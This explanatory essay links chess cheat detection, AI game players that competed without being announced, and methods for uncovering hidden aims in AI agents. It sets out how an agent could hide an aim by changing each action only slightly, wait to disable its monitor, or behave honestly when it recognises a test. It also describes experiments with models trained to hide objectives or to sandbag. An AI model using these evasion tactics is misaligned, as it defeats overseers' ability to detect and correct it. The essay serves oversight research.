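The gains for three and four moves come from Keren's simpler policy, so better timing would probably increase them. The numbers of games are also somewhat too low, because they leave out the correction for dependence between moves and because Keren's helper often won without using its full allowance. When allowed three moves, it used all three in only 44% of games.

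In 2022 Regan told TIME that one or two assisted moves per game could help a player and go undetected by his test, but that he could usually catch a player who took help on three moves per game for nine games. On the assumptions in the table, such a player would have an expected z-score between 2.3 and 3.9. That may be enough to support other evidence under FIDE's rules, but it is too low to establish cheating by itself.

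Detection depends heavily on knowing which games to examine. Regan notes that an early version of his model gave a z-score well above 2.50 for Feller on just 71 moves from four of nine games. That score is persuasive only if other evidence had already singled out those four games from the 126 possible sets of four.

Regan also told TIME that he would find any pattern of cheating in the long run, however occasional. But the help would raise the player's rating, as it did for Rausis. After a gain of 140 points, Regan's model predicts about half a match more per game. One well-timed engine move adds at most one match per game, so the higher rating would remove at least half of the excess. Even in the best case, the match test would then need about 500 games instead of 132.

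## AI players that competed without being announced

An AI system that plays for itself chooses every move, so it should be easier to recognise than a chess cheat who takes one or two engine moves per game. Developers have entered such systems in online games without telling opponents which player was the machine. Three well-documented cases are the Go account Master, the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, and Cicero, which negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy.

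### Master's 60 wins

In the last days of 2016, an unknown account began beating professionals on Tygem, a Korean Go server. It first used the name Magister, then Master, and moved to the Chinese server FoxGo at New Year. Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, reported for the European Go Federation that the account had 60 wins and no losses by 4 January. In one further game, Chen Yaoye's computer disconnected after a few moves, which technically counted as a draw, according to *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (Dou, 2017). Chen played again later that day and lost.

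DeepMind announced nothing beforehand, although Ke Jie, then the world number one, reportedly knew that he was playing a version of AlphaGo. Others had to judge from the games. Bambusch writes that suspicion grew as Master's wins mounted, and after about 50 of them Dou described an "essentially universal consensus" that Master was an AI.

The wins alone were almost enough to justify that suspicion. Draws are rare in Go, so the Elo formula gives a player's approximate chance of winning each game, and from this we can calculate the chance of winning 60 in a row:

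| Rating lead over every opponent | Chance of winning all 60 games |
|---|---|
| 0 points | about 1 in a billion billion |
| 200 points | 1 in 14 million |
| 400 points | 1 in 300 |
| 600 points | 15% |
| 800 points | 55% |

To match Master's streak, a human would have needed a rating several hundred points above the best professionals in the world. Master's opponents included the leading players, and the streak was the account's whole record, so the innocent explanations for Nakamura's streaks do not apply.

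Master's speed was weaker evidence that it was a machine than its record of wins. Contributors to a Life in 19x19 forum thread, started during the run, counted about ten games a day, played between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. China time. The time limits were around 20 or 30 seconds per move, so the humans had to play quickly too. HPCwire's *Humans Beware There's a New Alpha Dog on the Go Block* (2017) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of Master's "inhuman speed, barely pausing to think". But Master would still have looked like a machine if it had won the same 60 games more slowly, and a fast player who lost half of them would have looked like a fast human. The short time limits may also have made the wins easier. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom says in Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* that fast games favour computers.

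The games did not establish whose program Master was. In the forum thread *Who's playing in Tygem?*, pookpooi listed five other known or rumoured programs of professional strength, including AlphaGo. Contributors looked for hints in a crown symbol beside the account name and in a magazine's tweet joking about AlphaGo being "the master". Master's strength was a better clue, since Ke Jie, according to the thread, thought it much stronger than a rival program that he placed at about the level AlphaGo had shown against Lee Sedol.

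The Next Web (2017) reports that a DeepMind engineer, Aja Huang, revealed Master's identity in a public chatroom, and that the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, then confirmed it. Huang had been operating the account, and DeepMind staff later disclosed that the operator had twice entered a wrong move by accident. Master's opponents were therefore playing a person who relayed a program's moves, as a cheat would. They could not have determined from the game records whether they had faced a company's experiment or a dishonest human with a very good engine.

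### AlphaStar and the missing control groups

DeepMind gave more notice of its next public test. StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. In July 2019 its publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, invited players on the European server to opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar. Its announcement, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, said that the program would play anonymously, so that people would use their usual strategies, and that the results would count towards their ratings as normal. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that most players opted in. They knew that a machine was among their possible opponents, so they had reason to look for one.

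The most obvious sign of a machine player is that it can issue commands far faster than a person can. DeepMind removed this sign by limiting AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking again. Its peak rate of action was well below that of human players.

Players nevertheless singled out three accounts, and *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019) describes their evidence. Each account had a "barcode" name, a string of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost identical on screen. Two had won 53 of their 60 games and the third had won 52. The replays also showed no control groups, the shortcuts human players set up to select a whole squad with one key. One Reddit user suggested that AlphaStar was sending commands directly to the game through a software interface, which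 would leave no control groups in the replay.

Gong could not confirm this theory at the time, but the players had found the right accounts. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they had also noticed that all three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that the replays showed some actions that would be very hard for a human. Vinyals and colleagues confirm that AlphaStar could select any set of units, while people use control groups, which are less flexible.

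The barcode names and the 88% win rate were weak evidence. Many humans also use barcode names, and that win rate is normal for any strong player with a new account, because the account starts without a rating and meets weak opponents at first. The matching game counts were more informative, but people could notice them only by comparing accounts. The missing control groups were probably the best evidence, though nobody seems to have measured how often good human players play without them.

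Vinyals and colleagues write that they halted that stage of the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the final stage, they spread the games over several accounts and gave each a starting rating close to the program's estimated strength. This removed the matching counts and the run of easy wins.

The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, leaving roughly 180 people at that level or higher. Master had played better than any human could, but AlphaStar's results were within the human range, so a test based on strength alone could not have identified it. The only remaining evidence was the way it entered commands, which developers could disguise without changing its strategy.

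Knowing that AlphaStar was present also encouraged false alarms. In *AlphaStar in the Ladder*, a thread on Blizzard's European forum, one player guessed that two of their first five opponents had been the AI, because one rarely clicked a command more than once and the other countered attacks better than expected. AlphaStar played 360 test games. If the 90,000 ranked players averaged ten games each during the trial, about one opponent in 2,500 was AlphaStar, and the chance of meeting it twice in five games was around 1 in 625,000. The chance may have been higher for a player in placement matches, since AlphaStar also began with unranked accounts, but the guess was still almost certainly wrong about at least one opponent.

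### Cicero and the language of negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. Promises are not binding, so success depends on finding allies and judging when they will switch sides. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022.

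The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI agents, but it did not tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they were playing against one. It also hid usernames during play. Brown, Dinan and colleagues kept Cicero's presence secret because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected players who knew about it to treat it differently (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). They told all the participants afterwards and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

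Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents and 14.3% for an equal share among seven players. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 entrants. These results were excellent, but a human had a better record in the league, so Cicero's scores did not show that it was a machine.

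Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game, and no message during a game suggested that anyone thought it was an AI. After one game, one of its 82 opponents mentioned a suspicion that one of its accounts might be a bot, but other players did not follow this up. The researchers relied on what players wrote and did not question them during the games, so others may have had doubts they did not mention. Opponents also met Cicero only about three times each on average, with no visible username to connect one game with the next.

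An earlier experiment, using a version of Diplomacy without messages, is better evidence that the agent was hard to spot. Several players told the researchers that they had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it, but often could not tell it from the humans. Most of the people who played Cicero had no reason to look for an AI, much like the Spanish chess players who did not expect an engine.

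Cicero's developers had designed it to stay close to human behaviour. They trained its language model on 12.9 million messages from human games. Its planning used the same kind of penalty for unhuman play that Jacob and colleagues had applied in chess and Go:

adjusted value = expected value − λ × (difference from human play)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that Cicero used to predict other players, the probability of each action is proportional to

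(how often humans choose it) × e^(value of the action / λ)

Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. The planner gives B a probability of 22% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and 97% with λ = 0.02. Cicero chose its own orders using a related rule with λ = 0.003, so it would give up only a tiny amount of expected value to choose a more common action. Its orders could therefore be atypical, although the developers also applied the penalty for departing from human play when they trained the planner through games against itself.

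In a test before any filtering, experts judged that about 13% of the messages from Cicero's language model were inconsistent with the position on the board. The developers added filters to check messages before other players saw them, including 16 classifiers trained to distinguish real human messages from flawed imitations. In a small test, these caught 83% of the nonsensical messages. Some errors still got through, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked them because they had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and because people make similar mistakes.

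USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes a later study which found that Cicero won more through its strategy than through its communication. An opponent who studied its messages closely could therefore have missed the main source of its advantage.

### Knowing the player and knowing its aim

Players who recognised AlphaStar or Master learned very little about the program's objective. They already assumed it was playing to win, since that is the point of the game, and they were largely right. AlphaStar's main training reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But its developers had also rewarded it at times for following building plans taken from human games, and penalised it for straying from human play. A player who noticed the missing control groups had good evidence that the opponent was a machine, but couldn't infer any of these rewards from that.

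Master's 60 wins are overwhelming evidence of its strength, but the margins hardly show whether it aimed for narrow wins or only to win. Forty-five of the games ended in resignation and one on time. Master won the other 14 by 7.5 points or less, including two by half a point. A program that aimed for narrow wins, perhaps to conceal its strength, could have produced those scores, but so could one that, like AlphaGo, aimed only to win, whatever the margin. Resignations also explain part of the pattern, since human players who are far behind rarely continue to the final count.

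The record also didn't show why DeepMind had entered the program. Observers could imagine a publicity stunt, a rival company's debut or a prank. Hassabis later explained, in a statement that appears in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), that the company wanted to check that its new prototype was working as well as it had hoped.

In Diplomacy, a player's overall aim is obvious, but the other players need to know that player's current plan, such as whether an ally is about to attack. Identifying Cicero as a machine would not have revealed its plan. The developers made it largely honest by basing its messages on the orders it intended to give at the time, though it could change those orders as negotiations continued. They also added a filter that blocked messages likely to reduce its expected score, for example by warning a neighbour of an attack. Someone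 who read everything Cicero sent would find mostly truthful statements, but would not see the messages the filter had blocked.

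## What behaviour can show about the aims of a more capable agent

Regan's test works in chess partly because the reference engine is far stronger than any human suspect and about as strong as the best available helper. The test also relies on large collections of honest games, which show how often a player of a given rating finds the engine's move, and on the assumption that the player is trying to win. An overseer who suspects a very capable AI agent of having an undisclosed aim may have no strong enough reference, no baseline of honest behaviour and no known objective.

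### A reference as strong as the suspect

Overseers who can't judge an agent's actions could ask another AI system to score those actions. If the second system is weaker than the agent, it may mark a brilliant action as a mistake. If it is equally strong and trained in a similar way, it may share the agent's blind spots, and perhaps its hidden aim.

Even a superhuman Go program can have a serious blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program only to beat KataGo. It practised against frozen copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacker was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo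 by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

KataGo played its losing moves because it calculated that they were the best ones available. An official who checked the game using the same network and the same amount of search would have marked those blunders as good play. Checking with a different engine might not have helped, since the attacker's strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against.

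KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this stopped the original attacker but not new ones. One new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. After the researchers ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at a lower search setting. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, didn't remove the weakness either.

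Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%, but they measured this on only 24 games from the original attack. Given Tseng's results, a proper test would use an attacker trained against the new network. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the new networks have the same flaw.

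These flaws matter little in ordinary cheating cases, because normal games rarely reach the positions that expose them. An AI agent that knew which system was scoring it might steer towards such positions on purpose. Keeping the scoring system private would make this harder, because the Go attackers relied on unlimited queries. But their strategy also worked on unfamiliar programs, so a private system that resembles public ones may not be safe.

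### Checking whether answers fit together

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. The tester finds inputs whose correct answers must have a known relation, such as being equal, and checks whether the system's answers have it. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

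Chess has many such relations. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation of the game. Rotating a position without pawns or castling should not change the evaluation either. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela on these two relations and two others. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
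|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move was played, its estimate fell to zero. A beginner could see from the two estimates that something had gone wrong. Stockfish also failed some of the checks.

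Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions cut failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random samples can be misleading.

A good result on one check is also weak evidence about the others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. This reduced serious contradictions between the two forecasts from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but on a check that used Bayes' rule, serious contradictions rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

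Consistency checks find errors, but an agent can pursue a hidden aim without making any. A check can expose the aim only if it changes something that the aim depends on. In an experiment on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, then made each record better or worse and left the other details alone. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. An overseer could test for a hidden aim in the same way, by changing a fact that should be irrelevant, such as which company benefits from a decision.

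### Whose behaviour counts as honest?

Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of an AI agent to buy parts. It tells them to pay as little as possible, but every copy secretly favours the same supplier. An investigator who compares one copy with the other 999 will find nothing unusual. The copies' average behaviour already includes the favouritism, so the expected z-score of each copy is zero.

Comparing an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour fails for the same reason if the agent has always had the hidden aim. A chess player who cheats in every game has a rating that already reflects the help, and an agent that has always pursued a hidden aim likewise shows no change in behaviour.

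The overseer has no baseline population known to be both honest and as capable as the agent being tested. Older models are less capable, so a difference in behaviour might reflect skill rather than hidden aims. Another developer's agents may have different habits, or hidden aims of their own. As with outdated chess ratings, even a small error in the baseline will look like strong evidence of hidden aims once the record is long enough.

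It is more promising to compare the agent's behaviour when the hidden aim is at stake with its behaviour when it isn't. Chess.com did something similar when it compared the moves a player made just after leaving the game window with that player's other moves. If the purchasing agent overpays only when North is among the bidders, a general lack of skill can't explain the pattern. But the overseer must either already suspect North or check every supplier, and checking many suppliers raises the chance of a false alarm.

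Even an accurate baseline covers only the situations it came from. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical limits on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. Two agents with different internal models could behave identically in every situation observed so far and differently in the next one.

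### Skill and aim from the same record

Regan's model treats the player's goal as fixed and estimates the player's skill. If a player actually wanted a quick draw, some of their cautious moves would lower the model's estimate of their skill.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper was one of the first on the subject. The usual methods assume that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. If the observer knows neither the agent's skill nor its aim, very different agents can produce the same behaviour.

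Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent places 100 orders, and North and its rival South are each cheaper on half of them, always by $10.

| | Bought from North | Bought from South |
|---|---|---|
| North was cheaper (50 orders) | 50 | 0 |
| South was cheaper (50 orders) | 20 | 30 |

One explanation is that the buyer wants the lowest price but is clumsy. It compares prices on 60% of orders and picks the first supplier on the list, which is always North, on the other 40%. Another is that the buyer compares prices perfectly but wants North to get the business. To avoid suspicion, it favours North on a random 40% of orders and buys from the cheaper supplier on the rest.

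Both buyers always choose North when North is cheaper, and choose it 40% of the time when South is cheaper. Any given record of orders is exactly as likely to come from one buyer as from the other, so a million more orders would not help to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns an aim into actions a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any aim, some planner would produce that behaviour from that aim. One such planner ignores the aim and always produces the observed behaviour.

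Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the aim and the planner. By this measure, some useless explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the agent wants nothing and follows fixed habits, and another is that it wants to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the aim and the planner also adds almost no length, so the explanation that a buyer wants to save money and usually succeeds is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to waste money and usually fails.

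The result still leaves room for inferring an agent's aims. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that sensible explanations are more complex than useless ones. They also point out that people routinely infer each other's aims, and often agree, because they share assumptions about reasonable behaviour. An overseer can make such assumptions too. If the purchasing agent compares prices flawlessly in all its other work, it becomes hard to believe that the agent is merely clumsy, though an agent that hides its skill would remove this clue.

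According to earlier work described in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the agent sees its whole environment, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design new environments for it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

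An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell an aim from a mistake. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction, but the moves alone would also fit a model with a weak preference for keys.

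In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. An overseer who measured only route length would have had no reason to notice the preference. The preference did seem to make the model slightly less successful, since it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without the key.

### Measures of optimization

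Instead of asking what an agent wants, an overseer could ask how strongly it is steering towards something. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting this in bits. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how well they serve the aim, and find the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. If the share is p, the amount of optimization is

bits = log₂(1/p)

Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so an outcome in the top half scores 1 bit and one in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. About one honest performance in 3.5 million would reach a chess z-score of 5, which is nearly 22 bits on this scale.

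Counting bits of optimization requires an aim chosen in advance and probabilities for what would happen without steering. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin score 10 bits if the aim was to get heads, but any other sequence of ten flips also scores 10 bits if the observer decides afterwards that the aim was that exact sequence. If the coin is known to land heads 90% of the time, ten heads score only about 1.5 bits.

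MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on prediction, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It asks how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent has a certain aim. The observer imagines agents with that aim at every level of competence, each otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

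e^(β × expected value of the action)

A β of 0 gives random choices, and a larger β gives more reliable ones. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real agent, then subtracts the score of a purely random prediction:

goal-directedness = average log probability of the real choices − average log probability under random choice

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse walks towards cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best-fitting model gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

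The purchasing agent also chose the cheaper supplier 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19 nats per order for the aim of saving money. If the overseer also considers aims that depend on the supplier as well as the price, the best fit is a buyer that values buying from North almost as much as saving $10. The score then rises to 0.36, which is evidence that something besides price affects the choices. But the measure depends only on what the agent chose, so the clumsy buyer gets 0.36 too.

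The overseer must also decide which variables to consider. An overseer who didn't think to include the supplier would stop at 0.19 and treat the remaining variation as random error. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score is not evidence that an agent has no goal. But any agent whose actions are fully predictable gets the maximum score if the aim can refer to the actions themselves. The overseer must also be able to try other strategies in the same environment, so a record of past actions is not enough.

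A search over many possible aims can find the wrong one even for an honest agent. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' tests, an agent could reach any of several goal squares. With more goal squares, reaching one was easier and so gave less evidence that the agent was deliberately steering towards the real goal. The score from a search over many possible aims stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so looked as if it was aiming only for those.

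*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate skill from effort by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1. An overseer has to measure those abilities with separate tests, so an agent that held back equally on those tests and on the main task would appear less able than it is but fully committed.

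Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The purchasing example partly supports them, since its score nearly doubles when the observer adds a variable. But an overseer may not need an objective measure if they can reliably predict what the agent will do when North's interests conflict with the company's.

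### How much an agent can gain before a test finds it

An agent that changes its behaviour more can gain more for its hidden aim, but it also leaves more evidence. Suppose an overseer knows exactly how likely an honest agent and an agent with the hidden aim each are to produce any given record of one episode, such as a game or a day's work. After each episode, the overseer divides the hidden-aim agent's probability of producing the observed record by the honest agent's, and multiplies a running product by the result.

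If the agent is honest, a total that starts at 1 has a chance of at most a of ever reaching 1/a, as in Turk and Polson's test for chess. If the agent has the hidden aim, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of K per episode. K is the difference between the two kinds of behaviour, measured in nats. The test therefore flags the agent after about

ln(1/a) / K episodes

Turk and Polson checked a version of this formula on their simulated chess cheats. With heavy help, the logarithm grew by 0.313 per game, which predicts detection after 14.7 games for a = 0.01, close to the simulated median of 14. With moderate help, it grew by only 0.029 per game, which predicts detection after about 158 games. Their test doesn't require knowing how the cheat plays, so an ideal test would be at least as fast.

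The next step is to link K to what the agent gains. Score the outcome it secretly wants from 0 to 1, and let g be the rise in the average score. To raise the average by g, the agent must move at least that much probability from worse outcomes to better ones. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that two distributions that differ by K nats can't differ in the probability of any event by more than √(K/2). So

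g ≤ √(K/2), which means K ≥ 2g²

One well-timed engine move per game gained 0.19 in Keren's chess simulations. (The match with the mouse's score is a coincidence.) A gain of that size requires K to be at least 0.072, so an ideal test with a = 0.01 would need no more than about 64 games. The table gives the same calculation for smaller gains.

| Average gain per episode | Smallest possible K | Episodes needed, at most | Total gain by then |
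|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.072 | about 64 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | about 230 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | about 920 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | about 23,000 | 230 |

Halving the gain per episode quadruples the longest possible detection time, so the agent can collect twice as much before the test flags it. An agent that works on millions of small tasks could therefore gain a lot in total while barely changing its behaviour on any one of them.

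The bound is useful only to an overseer who knows the honest distribution. Suppose honest buyers mistakenly choose the more expensive supplier on 10% of orders, whichever supplier that is. The agent that favours North then differs from them by K = 0.21 nats per order, and an ideal test would flag it after about 22 orders. But if honest buyers take the first name on the list 40% of the time, K is zero and the test will never distinguish the agent from them.

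In chess, an official who knew a player's unaided results exactly could nearly reach the 64-game limit just by counting wins. A rise in the winning rate from 50% to 69% has a K of 0.074. Officials don't have that exact knowledge, because they learn a player's strength from the same results.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in every episode and that the overseer has time to respond. An agent could act honestly until it had a chance to do something irreversible, such as disabling the system that monitors it. K would be zero until then, and even a perfect test that flagged the act immediately would flag it too late for the overseer to prevent it.

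### What overseers can do that arbiters can't

An overseer can also experiment on an AI agent by returning it to an earlier point in a task with no memory of what came after, changing one detail, and seeing whether it chooses differently. The overseer can repeat this thousands of times, while a chess arbiter can't do it at all with a human player. This is the best reason to think that hidden aims may be easier to find in AI systems than the limits on passive observation suggest.

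No number of orders could separate the two buyers, so the overseer reruns ten orders on which South is cheaper, this time with South at the top of the list. The clumsy buyer will choose South every time, because both its habit and its price comparisons favour South, so a single purchase from North would rule out the clumsy buyer. The skilled buyer still favours North on 40% of orders, so the chance that it never chooses North in ten attempts is 0.6%.

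This kind of experiment also reduces the need for an honest baseline, because it compares the agent with itself. The overseer needs to know only which facts should be irrelevant, such as the order of the list for a buyer that is following its instructions. The overseer doesn't have to know how often an honest buyer makes mistakes, or be a better buyer than the agent.

The hard part is thinking of the right fact to change. Suppose the overseer tests 1,000 facts and wants a total false alarm risk of 1%. Each test then needs a threshold 1,000 times stricter, but the number of episodes per fact rises only from 64 to about 160 because of the logarithm in the formula. The total is about 160,000 episodes, which may be feasible for software. If the agent acts on its aim only when two particular facts occur together, there are almost 500,000 pairs to test, and the total exceeds 120 million episodes.

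Reruns could also help with irreversible acts, since an overseer can give the agent a simulated chance to commit one. But this works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from reality. An agent that recognises a test can behave honestly in every rerun, and its behaviour will then contain no evidence of its aim.

Looking inside the system might get around this. Arghal and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to read information from their grid-walking model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal, and its moves broadly fitted that map. This helps to separate skill from aim, because a wrong turn that would have been right on the model's own mistaken map probably results from the error in the map rather than from a different goal.

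The researchers could train the probes to find the true map, though, because they already knew it. An overseer looking for an undisclosed aim doesn't know what to train a probe to find. To learn how often overseers succeed anyway, researchers have to plant an aim themselves and see whether other people can discover it.

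## Experiments on AI models with known hidden aims or abilities

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the teams succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the other three could also examine its internal workings and training data.

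The unsuccessful team's result suggests that behaviour alone was not enough, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one team and one model. The successful teams had two extra kinds of access, so the comparison does not show whether they needed both. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents about what the scoring systems supposedly rated highly. An overseer would find no such documents if a model had picked up an aim by accident.

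### Planted aims and automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour to two models with example conversations and to the other two with documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

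The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, so each figure below is based on 896 investigations.

| What the auditor could do | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
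| Chat, and have it continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choose the opening words of many of its replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and read records of standard safety tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, and adjust its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all relied on behaviour and did better than every tool for examining or adjusting the model's internal activity. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

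Unlike someone studying a record of past actions, though, the auditor in these experiments chose what the model would respond to and could make it write text that an ordinary user would never see.

Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Having the model continue raw text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours taught through documents, perhaps because this resembled its training and drew out parts of those documents. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

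Thinking of the right hypothesis was often the hardest step. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic staff, because the auditor had no reason to mention where it worked. When the auditor made the model write messages as a user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations. An overseer of the purchasing agent that favours North would also have difficulty thinking of the right hypothesis.

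Repeating an investigation helps less than average success rates suggest, because an auditor that never tries the right question will keep failing. Auditors using ordinary chat found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts, but almost never found some others.

In Regan's terms, the benchmark measures sensitivity but not safety. All 56 models had something to find and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest model. False accusations may be a problem, because when the researchers adjusted models' internal activity towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads.

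### Withheld ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, included honest models in a test of sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the ability. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

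The first team gave the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These habits did not lower the models' scores, but they could make an honest model look suspicious.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts, and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

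The investigators went wrong mainly by relying on behaviour. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. In an earlier practice game with simpler sandbaggers, the investigators had mostly succeeded by reading answers and trying prompts. Kasparov could tell weakened engines from human masters in 2012, but this might have been much harder if the engines had copied the mistakes of real players, as Maia does.

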